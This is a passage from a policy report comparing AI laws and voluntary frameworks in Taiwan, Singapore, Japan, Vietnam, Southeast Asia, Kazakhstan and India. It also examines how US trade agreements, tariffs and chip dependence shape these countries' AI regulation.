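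The Act has twenty articles and lists seven principles, including human autonomy, transparency and accountability. According to PPC Land, it imposes no penalties on private companies. The premier convenes a national committee on AI strategy, and the government must review all its laws within two years and change any that conflict with the Act.

The explanatory notes to Taiwan's principles cite the foreign texts behind each one. The safety principle draws on Singapore's voluntary framework for generative AI, and the sustainability principle refers to the Hiroshima code. For transparency, Taiwan used the EU's voluntary 2019 ethics guidelines rather than the binding AI Act. The notes are unusually clear evidence of imitation, and they show that a government can borrow ideas from the EU without adopting its binding rules.

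Binding duties could still follow. Article 16 requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to promote a risk classification framework in line with international standards. Regulators for fields such as health, finance and transport can use this framework to write their own rules. The Act already requires clear warnings on products or systems that a regulator designates as high-risk. The framework will therefore have little effect on a company until its own regulator acts on it.

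This could let Taiwan follow the EU in some sectors and not in others. For example, the health regulator could model its rules for AI in medical devices on European ones, which would let device exporters reuse much of their EU compliance work, while the regulator for hiring or lending did nothing. The two-year review should end in early 2028, shortly after the first European high-risk duties begin, so officials may be able to see what exporters must do to comply with them before finishing the review.

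The American technology industry has pressed Taiwan for a light AI law. The Disruptive Competition Project praised Japan's reliance on existing law, warned that South Korea's stricter duties might put off foreign providers in a "race to attract critical foreign investment", and wanted Taiwan to learn from both cases. This pressure comes from companies that want to sell in Taiwan, so it is weak evidence about Taiwanese firms that want to sell abroad.

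### How Singapore lets companies prove good practice

Singapore's regulators published a voluntary framework for AI governance in 2019 and later added versions for generative AI and for AI agents. They said in 2023 that they wanted to learn how companies were using AI before deciding whether to regulate it. Parliament has passed binding rules against particular harms, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates, but has not passed an equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses.

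Singapore's more unusual contribution is AI Verify, a testing toolkit that the government launched in 2022 and released as open-source software the following year. A company can run it on its own computers, without handing its model or its customers' data to anyone else. The toolkit has two parts:

1. Technical tests measure how a model behaves. For a lending model, they can show whether it wrongly rejects one group more often than another, which inputs most affect its decisions, and how far its results change when the data contain errors.
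2. Process checks ask for evidence of how the company manages the system, under eleven principles that include fairness, human oversight and accountability. The company might have to show who can overrule the model and how it records complaints.

The software puts the results into a report that the company can give to customers. There is no pass mark, and the government doesn't certify the product, so a report can either reassure a buyer or reveal a serious problem. The original tests were designed for models that sort cases or predict numbers. Singapore later added separate tools for testing applications built on language models.

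Published mappings between frameworks, often called crosswalks, may help exporters most. In 2023 Singapore and the US standards agency NIST matched AI Verify's process checks with NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Singapore later matched them with ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that Infosys uses. If an American customer asks how a Singaporean supplier follows the NIST framework, the supplier can use the crosswalk to find which of its existing documents it needs to answer each question.

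Suppose a firm in Singapore sells recruitment software in the United States and Europe. Customers in each market want 50 pieces of evidence, and 40 of these are the same in substance. Without a mapping between the two sets of requirements, the firm may prepare all 100 separately. With a complete mapping, it prepares the 40 shared items once and 10 more for each market, or 60 in total. A European-style law at home wouldn't reduce that number, because the firm already has its European evidence. The law would add work only for local rivals that don't export, each of which would have to prepare 50 items.

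An exporter that mainly wants to save money would be content with the mapping, which wouldn't require the government to regulate anyone, though one that wants to burden its rivals would still prefer the law. The theory of trading up leaves room for this narrower kind of help, which may explain why exporters in countries like Singapore don't lobby for stricter rules.

But the saving is smaller if foreign authorities won't accept the evidence, and following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't establish compliance with the EU AI Act. The mappings should work best with American companies, which set their own supplier requirements, and less well with European regulators. Exporters won't know how much of the work they could reuse for Europe until the EU finishes its technical standards.

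Foreign technology companies also helped shape Singapore's approach. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce were founding members of the foundation that maintains AI Verify. These companies sell AI in Singapore and would prefer one set of tests to a different law in each country. Their support is consistent with Singapore trying to attract developers as well as help its exporters.

### Attracting developers or reaching foreign customers

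Governments may be keeping the legal duties in these laws light to attract AI developers, or they may want the same foreign customers as a country that copies the EU and have found a less burdensome way to reach them.

Much in Japan's plans supports the first reading, including promises to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", attract private investment and encourage AI companies to locate there. Meta warned in its comments that unpredictable criteria for regulating models could endanger AI development in Japan, an argument that a government competing for investment would take seriously.

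However, a light law is a weak way to attract investment because a developer in California benefits from it without hiring anyone in Tokyo. Cheap electricity, tax incentives and permission to train on copyrighted works are better reasons to move. A light law may persuade developers to release products there sooner, which matters to a government that wants its people to use more AI.

The second reading better fits what governments have built. Singapore wouldn't need line-by-line mappings to foreign standards if it only wanted to leave developers alone. Japan's panel explicitly linked interoperability with access to foreign markets, and JEITA and Salesforce made the same link. Japan has also tightened its rules when the EU offered something in return. It added special protections for European data to obtain its adequacy decision, but the AI Act offers no comparable reward.

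Neither reading covers Japan's main stated reason for its light law, which is to get its own companies and public services to use more AI. The government links this goal to labour shortages, low domestic investment and stagnant wages. The law would make sense on those grounds even if Japan exported no AI and attracted no foreign developers. Taiwan's motives are harder to judge, because its law borrows openly from international texts but leaves the decisions that would affect exporters to individual regulators.

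Governments' later choices should help show whether they are seeking European customers or competing for developers. A government seeking European customers would support laboratories that can test products against EU requirements and try to get the EU to recognise their results. A government competing for developers would cut or delay its own AI requirements when a rival did. For instance, if Taiwan's regulators dropped planned rules after South Korea extended its grace period for fines, that would suggest competition for developers.

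Japan's most recent change doesn't fit such a race. The government began revising its plan only six months after adopting it. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that officials had in mind the growing risk of cyberattacks from advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the second plan, adopted in July 2026, the government keeps the voluntary approach but promises to continue reviewing Japan's AI rules, including the Promotion Act. If Japan does add binding duties, it will probably do so more out of fear of what the models can do than for access to the European market.

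## Vietnam, its neighbours and India

Vietnam depends on exports, as Japan, Taiwan and Singapore do, but it chose a binding law with European wording. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Foreign-owned factories make most of the country's exports, so Vietnam is a test of investing up as well as trading up. Its largest export market is the United States, which has no comparable federal law. If the rules in export markets shape a country's own, Vietnam had less reason than many exporters to follow the EU.

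### What Vietnam's law requires

Vietnam's AI law sorts AI systems into three risk levels, according to the English text on the government's news portal (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A high-risk system could do significant harm to life, health, people's rights, or public and national interests. A medium-risk system could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

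Suppose a company in Hanoi sells hospitals a program that reads chest X-rays. It has to go through these steps:

1. Before launch, the company decides which level its program belongs to. If the answer is medium or high, it must compile a file on the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal.
2. A high-risk program then needs a conformity assessment. The prime minister issues a list of high-risk systems, and for some of them a registered or recognised outside body must do the assessment. For the others the company may do it itself.
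3. Once hospitals use the program, the company must keep managing its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make sure people can intervene and report serious incidents. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically and can order a company to suspend one.

Apart from the notification, this is close to the high-risk chapter of the EU AI Act. The transparency rules are also similar. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system and label deepfakes, and providers must put machine-readable marks on generated audio, images and video. The EU also requires these marks on text.

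The bans in Vietnam's AI law are narrower than Europe's. The law forbids using AI to exploit vulnerable groups, to systematically deceive people with simulated persons or events in ways that cause them serious harm, or to spread falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It does not specifically ban social scoring, emotion recognition at work or scraping faces from the internet.

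Unlike the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law includes a rule on compensation. If a hospital's AI X-ray program injures a patient even though everyone followed the regulations, the hospital must normally pay, and can then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the program. The law doesn't set fines, which the government must fix by decree.

Systems already running on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. New systems get no grace period.

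### What the law offers industry

Ten of the AI law's 35 articles concern infrastructure, technology, skills and support for companies, while seven concern classifying and managing risk. AI firms qualify for the highest incentives available under several existing laws, including the Law on Digital Technology Industry. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes that law as covering semiconductors, AI and digital assets. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives digital products preferences in public purchasing. Two months later, the AI law repealed the earlier law's chapter on AI but left the rest of its support for industry in place.

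The new law adds vouchers for computing power and data, priority for AI products in public tenders, and a state fund that may take risks ordinary budgets can't. To lower the cost of complying, it also gives start-ups and small firms free template files and help paying for conformity assessments. A company that tests its system in a regulatory sandbox can ask officials to reduce or waive its duties based on the results.

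One provision for industry could burden foreign suppliers. The prime minister may list important AI applications in essential sectors that must run on national AI infrastructure. That infrastructure can include private investment, so the effect on foreign cloud companies will depend on what the government counts as part of it.

### How the drafts changed

Vietnam's government finished its AI law after about two months of public drafting. The 10 October 2025 draft of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) was much closer to the EU AI Act than the version deputies passed.

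| Subject | October 2025 draft | Law of 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | A fourth, "unacceptable" risk level | No fourth level; a list of prohibited acts |
| General-purpose models | Duties on every provider, heavier ones for systemic risk | No separate duties |
| Foreign providers | All need a legal representative in Vietnam | Those with high-risk systems need a contact point; some need a representative |
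| Fines | Could be a share of worldwide revenue | Left to the government |
| Decisions by high-risk systems | Right to ask for an explanation of the decision | General information on how the system works |
| Companies' internal research and testing | Exempt | No exemption |
| Start of high-risk duties | 18 months after the law takes effect | At once for new systems |

*Vietnam* (2025), a note by the international law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the October draft's rules on general-purpose models as based on EU concepts. The final law mentions such models only as something the state should help to build. *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) points out that requiring every foreign provider to have a local representative went beyond the EU Act, and reports experts' warnings that the draft's demands and penalties could discourage foreign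 investment.

Foreign software companies had objected to parts of an earlier draft of Vietnam's AI law. In a submission of 20 October, *Vietnam* (2025), the Business Software Alliance (BSA) asked the ministry to drop requirements to keep data in the country, concentrate on high-risk systems and allow more time. A month later the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented a new draft. According to Dinh (2025), in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, it no longer required foreign providers to register or to store data locally, and it eased the requirements for general-purpose models. The timing is consistent with the lobbying having influenced the draft, but doesn't prove that it did.

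VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reports that the November draft included fines of up to 2 percent of a company's revenue in severe cases, and 2 percent of worldwide revenue for repeat offenders. The ordinary maximum for an organisation was 2 billion dong, about $76,000. Providers and operators of high-risk systems could also owe compensation without being at fault. Less than three weeks later, the law passed without the revenue-based fines, according to the headline of MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. It isn't clear who persuaded the drafters to remove them. Such fines weren't a purely European idea in Vietnam, since Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations* notes that several Vietnamese laws already had them. The government could still bring them back by decree.

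Many members of the National Assembly wanted changes to the rules on the national AI committee, the development fund and the protection of vulnerable groups, Nam Anh (2025) reported in *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* the day before the vote. The final text has no committee, and the ministry took over coordination. Of 434 deputies, 429 voted for the law.

Some changes tightened the law. The October draft exempted systems that a company was only researching or testing internally, but the final text exempts only defence, security and cryptography. EuroCham, which represents European companies in Vietnam, had criticised the exemption for research and testing. At a workshop on 15 October, it also asked for a wider scope, explicit protection for children, duties on users and a clearer definition of high risk (EuroCham, 2025). The final law has a wider scope, names children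 among the groups that AI must not exploit, and gives users a few duties.

This is the closest any of the Asian laws has come so far to investing up. European investors asked for a broader law, while the mainly American software industry wanted a narrower one. The evidence is still weak, because EuroCham made a few suggestions about a draft that already contained the European duties, and none of them would have required Vietnamese rivals to follow Europe's test procedures.

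### What has happened since March 2026

Much of the law could not work without further rules, which the ministry also wrote in a hurry. In *Vietnam* (2026), submitted on 12 February, BSA complained of an extremely short consultation. The government published the main implementing rules, Decree 142, on 7 May, more than two months after the law took effect. It had relaxed the deadlines for reporting incidents, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). The decree defined high-risk systems by reference to the prime minister's list, which did not yet exist.

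The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins wrote, after the decree but before the list, that the government had neither launched the notification portal nor announced a formal alternative. Providers of new medium-risk systems therefore had to notify the ministry but had no official way to do so.

Five American business groups wrote to the prime minister on 20 May. In BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), they asked for 18 to 24 months' grace for new systems, for assurance that general-purpose models would not count as high-risk by default, and for companies to be able to rely on international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. They also wanted the government to remove all the numerical triggers, such as numbers of users or computing power, that several ministries had proposed for the list. Finally, they asked it to "reinstate" an exemption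 from penalties for first offences, so an earlier version of the decree must have had one.

The groups wrote that the decree could undermine Resolution 57, the Communist Party's programme for growth through science and technology. They also cited the trade framework that the two governments had announced in October 2025.

The prime minister issued the list on 30 June. Vietnam Briefing's *46 high-risk AI systems to face enhanced regulatory oversight in Vietnam* (2026) reports that it names 46 systems in six sectors. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* reports that it specifies who must do the conformity assessment for each system and gives extra time to those running before 15 August 2026. Newer systems on the list should have had to comply since that date, more than a year before the first European high-risk deadline.

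Penalties lag behind. In May the Ministry of Public Security proposed heavier ones for spreading AI-made fakes, but in a draft decree on cybersecurity and personal data (Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026)). This may prove typical, because a one-party state has an obvious interest in suppressing false content and already has police and laws for the purpose. Checking the quality of a lending model's training data requires quite different skills, and nobody outside Vietnam is waiting for the result.

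### European words, Vietnamese force

Vietnam openly borrowed from abroad in writing its AI law. Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the law's concepts as taken from the EU AI Act. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the state news agency, explains that the drafters took their safeguards for high-risk systems from the EU and South Korea and their support for industry from Japan.

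Vietnam mainly left out the provisions that give the European Act its force: the large fines, the duties on model developers and a high-risk list fixed in legislation. Vietnam's prime minister can change its high-risk list at any time without asking the National Assembly. Changes could make the law stricter as easily as weaker, so companies can't plan around them. Officials can still suspend a system, and the compensation rule could cost a hospital or bank more than a fine would. Vietnam's law is weaker than the European Act in some ways, but it also gives the government more discretion and everyone else less certainty.

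The text of Vietnam's law gives little support to trading up. An exporter that had already passed a European test would want Vietnam to accept the result. The October draft came close to this, because it treated results recognised under treaties or international standards as equivalent. The final law only encourages international cooperation on recognising results. The timing also counts against trading up, because in 2025 no exporter could yet have held a European certificate for a high-risk system.

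Vietnamese companies don't seem to have been in a position to ask for European rules anyway. FPT (2025), a large Vietnamese software exporter, said in its comments on the October draft that the domestic industry is young and that many firms lack good data and don't yet treat it as a strategic asset. A law requiring careful control of training data would be expensive for firms like these. The Vietnamese chamber of commerce wanted a flexible framework that would make the country a regional hub for innovation.

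Officials gave other reasons for legislating. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) cites the need to "institutionalise the Politburo's resolutions". VietNamNet's *NA Standing Committee debates draft law on artificial intelligence* lists competitiveness, risk management, human rights and digital sovereignty among the aims. Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the ministry was presenting its risk-based rules while appealing to international companies to invest in research, training and infrastructure. None of these reasons is access to the European market, and the Party's programme seems the best explanation of why Vietnam legislated when it did.

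Dependence on American customers doesn't seem to have stopped Vietnam from borrowing European ideas. If smaller countries adopt the rules of the market they sell to, as Drezner argues, Vietnam should have chosen something more like Singapore's voluntary tools. But American firms disliked several of the European elements that Vietnam dropped. One reading is that the United States limits how far Vietnam follows Europe but gives it nothing else to copy, because there is no federal AI statute.

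That reading has a weakness. The phones, clothes and furniture that Vietnam sells to Americans would hardly come under an AI law, so the pressure must come through American technology suppliers and trade talks. Yet Vietnam refused those suppliers a grace period for new systems and, in the decree, the exemption for first offences. A government that was mainly afraid of losing American business would probably have granted both, since it would have lost little by doing so.

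### Southeast Asia's voluntary guide

Vietnam's neighbours have been slower to legislate. The ten governments then in ASEAN published a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later. The guide advises companies to assess risks, decide how closely people should supervise a system and tell users when they are dealing with AI, but no authority enforces it, and it doesn't name any uses as unacceptable.

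Reuters reported in 2023 that EU officials had toured Asian capitals to persuade governments to adopt AI rules like Europe's, and had received a lukewarm response. That October it reported that ASEAN's draft AI guide had gone to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and that technology executives liked it because it kept compliance costs down. This doesn't prove that the companies talked ASEAN out of a stricter text. ASEAN works by consensus and rarely binds its members, so a voluntary guide was likely regardless of who commented on it.

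None of the three larger neighbours had a general AI law in force when 2026 began:

- Thailand came closest to copying Europe. A draft decree of 2022 had banned and high-risk categories much like those in the European Commission's proposal. In 2025 the government's digital transactions agency consulted on a looser plan that would leave regulators in each sector to decide what is high-risk.
- Malaysia issued voluntary national guidelines in September 2024 to support its AI development roadmap, and its digital ministry then began work on a bill.
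- Indonesia has relied on a 2023 ministerial circular about AI ethics. Officials said in 2025 that the national AI roadmap they were preparing was meant to attract foreign investment.

Thailand's retreat is the most interesting of these because it happened while the EU was finishing its Act, when the commercial reason for matching it should have been growing. Vietnam hasn't pressed the others to follow its own law either. At a forum on AI in law-making in August 2026, its deputy prime minister called on ASEAN to develop principles for using AI (Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026)).

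### Kazakhstan and India

Kazakhstan borrowed from Europe with even less commercial reason. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed an AI law in November 2025 that took effect in January 2026. It grades systems by risk, and its bans on social scoring and on reading people's emotions without their consent resemble European ones. Tokayev presented AI as part of a plan to make the country fully digital within three years. The EU is a large customer of Kazakhstan, but it buys mostly crude oil, which the AI Act doesn't cover, so imitation explains the law far better than market access does.

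India, by contrast, sells software and business services to Europe on a large scale, and the AI Act can reach Indian firms directly through their European clients. Yet the electronics and IT ministry decided against a new law in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025. The drafting committee thought existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights could deal with many of the risks, and that the government should fill gaps as they appear. The guidelines include "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles and recommend voluntary commitments, a database of AI incidents and a group to coordinate ministries.

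India's exporters have less to gain from a matching law than the device maker in the earlier example. Much of India's software industry writes and runs systems for clients abroad, so such a law would burden few local rivals. American clients matter more to these firms than European ones, which gives them another reason to prefer contracts and private certificates to a European-style law.

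## American trade pressure and the competition for AI investment

American companies lobbied over the AI laws of Vietnam, Taiwan and South Korea. Since 2025 the American government, which has far more bargaining power than any company, has also been negotiating with Asian countries over tariffs. The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) reports that the United States caps its tariff on Japanese goods at 15 percent in return for a promised $550 billion of investment. The American government says it could raise the rate to 20 percent if Japan doesn't deliver.

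A tariff increase of five percentage points would add $5 billion in annual duties for a country that sells Americans $100 billion of goods a year. Few governments would accept that to keep a clause in an AI law. If Washington made a particular AI rule a condition of lower tariffs, most of its trading partners would probably comply, so it matters a great deal whether Washington has done this.

### What the trade agreements require

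In 2025 President Trump imposed "reciprocal" tariffs of 10 to 41 percent on nearly all countries, then negotiated lower rates with governments that offered concessions. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a comparison by the American technology industry association CCIA, lists ten full agreements, including those with Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan, and treats the deals with South Korea and India as frameworks for later talks.

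After signing, each side must complete its own legal procedures and notify the other before these agreements take effect. According to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in July that the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify. The law firm DFDL reports in *US Indonesia Trade Deal* that Indonesia had not yet confirmed completing its procedures.

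| Partner | Text | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Full agreement, signed October 2025 | Ratification undecided in July 2026 |
| Indonesia | Full agreement, 2026 | Domestic procedures not confirmed as complete |
| Taiwan | Full agreement, signed 2026 | Takes effect the day after the last notification |
| South Korea | Tariff and investment deal, 2025 | Framework for further talks |
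| Japan | Tariff and investment deal, 2025 | 15 percent cap kept in the tariffs proposed in November 2026 |
| Vietnam | Framework, October 2025 | Full agreement still under negotiation in November 2026 |

The main texts of the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements don't mention AI. Earlier trade agreements in the region treated AI as an area for cooperation. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) counted 14 agreements in Asia and the Pacific that referred to AI by January 2025, nine of which had provisions specifically about it. The new agreements could still restrict AI rules through general clauses on digital trade.

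Article 3.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), as reproduced by the American Presidency Project, requires Malaysia to refrain from "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services". A rule that binds every seller of recruitment software complies with this, but a duty on developers above a computing threshold is more open to challenge, because in a middle power only foreign developers may be large enough to reach it. Malaysia could argue that such a threshold is allowed if its wording treats all developers equally, since Article 3.2 omits the phrase "in law or in fact", which the agreement's article on digital taxes uses to define discrimination. A footnote also preserves Malaysia's right "to regulate in the public interest". The Indonesian clause, in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), has no such footnote.

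Malaysia's agreement with the United States bars it from making American companies hand over "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. CCIA finds similar clauses in all ten agreements. Regulators can still demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection, so a law that makes companies keep records and produce them after an accident would still be allowed. The clause is a bigger obstacle to testing before release. A government institute that wanted to examine a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be asking for proprietary technology before allowing a sale, and the exception mentions source code and algorithms but not weights.

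Malaysia and Indonesia must admit American goods that meet American or international standards without further conformity assessment. Indonesia's annex requires it to accept clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as enough evidence that an American-made medical device meets Indonesian requirements for sale, and to accept cars built to American safety standards. If Indonesia copied the high-risk chapter of the EU's AI Act, Indonesian and German makers of diagnostic devices would need the new assessment, while an American maker with FDA clearance could probably avoid it.

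The testing clause weakens the case for trading up. Exporters want a strict home law partly because it burdens their rivals, but the clause would let some of the strongest rivals escape that burden. Local firms that sell only at home would have a new reason to object, since the law would put them at a disadvantage against American firms. However, the clause covers goods, so it probably doesn't protect recruitment software sold as an online service.

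Several US trade partners have agreed to clauses that require them to publish draft rules, invite comments from foreign companies and consider the effects of new rules before adopting them. These are sensible practices, and they also give American companies more time to object. Vietnam, which is not bound by such a clause, took about two months to draft its AI law in public. Malaysia must also consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". This requirement could complicate a deal between Malaysia and the EU to recognise each other's AI tests.

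American trade pressure sometimes protects or strengthens regulation. The Malaysian agreement forbids the country to weaken its labour laws and requires it to reverse any past weakening meant to encourage trade or investment. Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, reports that the country's lower tariff that summer depended on promised reforms against forced labour. The United States could also use trade agreements to stop countries from weakening AI safety rules to attract trade or investment, but it hasn't.

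### How strong the tariff threat is

If Malaysia or Indonesia makes a new trade agreement that threatens essential American interests, the United States may end its own agreement with that country and restore the original reciprocal tariff. The threat to restore the tariff has lost its legal basis. The Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the emergency law behind the reciprocal tariffs doesn't allow a president to impose tariffs, according to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

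Washington then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, under which the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates unfair foreign practices and can respond with tariffs. In November 2026, after an eight-month investigation of 16 trading partners, the USTR proposed new tariffs on 14 of them. The stated reason was excess industrial capacity, which is unrelated to AI rules, but the tariffs still affect the bargaining. Malaysia is negotiating to keep its total rate at or below 19 percent, and Cambodia's rate could rise if talks go badly.

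The USTR also publishes a yearly report on foreign trade barriers, which American negotiators use. It covers 63 trading partners and draws partly on complaints from companies. There were 167 submissions for the 2026 edition, including one in which the Consumer Technology Association (2025) called the report "an important national resource." The USTR (2026) presents that edition as a record of how its new agreements are removing the barriers.

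The list of foreign trade barriers in the US government's annual National Trade Estimate report can change quickly. The Biden administration dropped many complaints about digital rules in 2024, and the Trump administration restored them a year later. JETRO notes that the 2025 edition mentioned value added tax once, while the 2026 edition raises it for 56 economies. An AI law that Washington leaves out this year could appear in the next report.

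South Korea has faced the most direct demands on digital policy. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) describes a new section on public purchasing of AI infrastructure, in which the USTR objects to limits that the science ministry placed on bids to supply high-performance chips in May 2025. The USTR also complained about a bill to regulate online platforms and about limits on sending location data abroad. These complaints concern favouritism towards Korean firms and control of data, not the AI Basic Act's duties on high-impact systems.

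In April 2026 the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told a congressional hearing that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU, while his office was investigating them under Section 301 (The Korea Times, 2026). In Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* (2026), he cites France, which had tried to raise its digital services tax to 6 percent and then put the increase on hold. "We have tools at our disposal," he said. The Korean trade ministry responded to the report by promising continued close consultation (Lee, 2026, *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*).

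### Whether American pressure changed an AI rule

The agreements cover several rules that Washington wanted removed. Malaysia must stop requiring American cloud providers and social media platforms to pay 6 percent of their local revenue into a domestic fund, and Indonesia must exempt American companies from its local content requirements. In *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, Melinda St. Louis (2026), a campaigner at the American consumer group Public Citizen, says Trump "bullied" countries into these deals by threatening tariffs. The governments got lower tariff rates in return, but they negotiated under a threat that the Supreme Court later found unlawful.

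Neither agreement's main text contains a comparable demand about AI safety duties, partly because Malaysia and Indonesia had no general AI laws to object to. The bill that Malaysia's digital ministry has been preparing will be a better test of American pressure.

Vietnam is the most likely case of American pressure changing an AI law. The two governments announced their trade framework in October 2025, a month before the drafters eased the rules for foreign providers. That timing is consistent with both pressure from Washington and the lobbying by American software companies, so it doesn't show which of them influenced the drafters.

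Later events suggest that Washington's influence had limits. Vietnam needed a tariff deal but still refused to give new systems a grace period. It was also under pressure over intellectual property, for which the USTR (2026) named it a Priority Foreign Country, the office's most serious category.

South Korea's suspension of fines is harder to link to trade. Korean legislators were already proposing delays months before the tariff deal, and Korean companies wanted relief for their own reasons. American demands may have made the government more comfortable with suspending the fines, but it would probably have done so anyway.

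### What governments offer investors

A government competing for data centres or AI laboratories can offer tax relief, land, electricity, freedom to train on copyrighted works, or lighter legal obligations on AI. Only the last of these weakens safety rules, and it may be the least useful for attracting a data centre.

A small difference in electricity prices can matter more to a data centre operator than the fines under an AI law. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a price one cent lower per kilowatt-hour saves the operator about $8.8 million a year. The highest fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is about $20,000. Fines are only part of the cost of an AI law, but most of the other costs fall on whoever sells or uses AI in the country, wherever the computing happens. A data centre in Malaysia that serves customers in Germany gains little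 from a light Malaysian AI law, because its customers' systems must meet the EU's rules.

The United Arab Emirates has been the most successful middle power in this competition. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, which Chatham House, the British think tank, attributes to its use of its capital, energy and geopolitical position. In *The Awareness Gap*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht similarly writes that the country had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and that it persuaded Washington to relax its export rules. Neither Chatham House nor Leicht attributes the country's success to light AI regulation.

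The EU, which has the strictest AI law, is also competing for AI investment, mainly with subsidies. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Earlier that month it had postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but it gave reasons other than attracting investment.

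Copyright exceptions are different because they depend on where a developer trains its model. A company that trains a model in Japan can sell it elsewhere, so a country that allows free use of books and images for training may attract developers who sell little there. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed most uses of protected works for data analysis since 2019, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis if the user has lawful access to the work. Both laws came before the boom in generative AI, so neither government wrote its exception to win a particular generative AI investment. The exceptions reduce protection for authors rather than for the people whom safety duties protect.

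Regulatory sandboxes like Vietnam's come closer to a cut in safety rules because they can lead to lighter obligations. But they are open to any company and the relief depends on test results, so they are quite different from exempting one investor in exchange for a data centre.

Companies warn that rules affect their decisions, as Amazon's cloud business did in South Korea. These warnings are weak evidence that rules change where companies locate, because a company can give one without acting on it and may win a lighter law. Officials may still loosen AI rules in response, as many American states loosened environmental standards even though those standards had little effect on where firms went.

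None of the concessions in the Asian AI laws was tied to a named investment. When Vietnam, Japan and South Korea lightened or withheld duties and fines, they did so for every company, including domestic ones. Clear evidence of undercutting would be a document or a sequence of events showing that a government dropped a particular duty to secure a particular project.

### Dependence on American models and chips

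Middle powers also need access to products that other countries control. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. Any hospital in Seoul or software firm in Bangalore that relied on either model lost access to it, even though its own government hadn't made the decision.

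The suspension shows that dependence is dangerous, but it is weak evidence that dependence discourages strict AI laws. Washington was not punishing any country for its rules. Users in lightly regulated Japan lost access along with users in South Korea, so a permissive AI law offered no protection. Governments could reasonably respond by seeking several suppliers, or models they can run themselves, without changing their AI laws.

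Washington does tie access to cooperation on other matters. Under its agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia, the United States may consider a partner's help on security when it administers export controls, which can cover advanced chips. In return, Malaysia has to align with the American controls. Brookings warns that if middle powers build independent AI capacity together, Washington might attach conditions to chip licences or tighten the terms of cloud contracts. Chatham House expects countries that side fully with one superpower to face pressure to adopt its standards and regulations, even against their own preferences. Both are forecasts, and neither source cites a case of the United States withholding chips over a safety rule.

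*Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect*, published by the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, argues that the EU used the size of its market to set rules for large technology companies, but that its dependence on their technology has now become a weakness. If so, the weakness should be greater for Malaysia or Kenya, which have smaller markets and the same suppliers.

But middle powers depend on the United States to different degrees, and the strictness of their AI laws doesn't match their dependence. Brookings points out that Japan and South Korea have some protection because they supply memory chips, materials and production equipment that the American industry needs. Even so, Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Vietnam has much less to withhold than Japan, yet its AI law is binding and Japan's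 is voluntary, which is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence decided how strict the laws are.

### Whether middle powers can constrain developers

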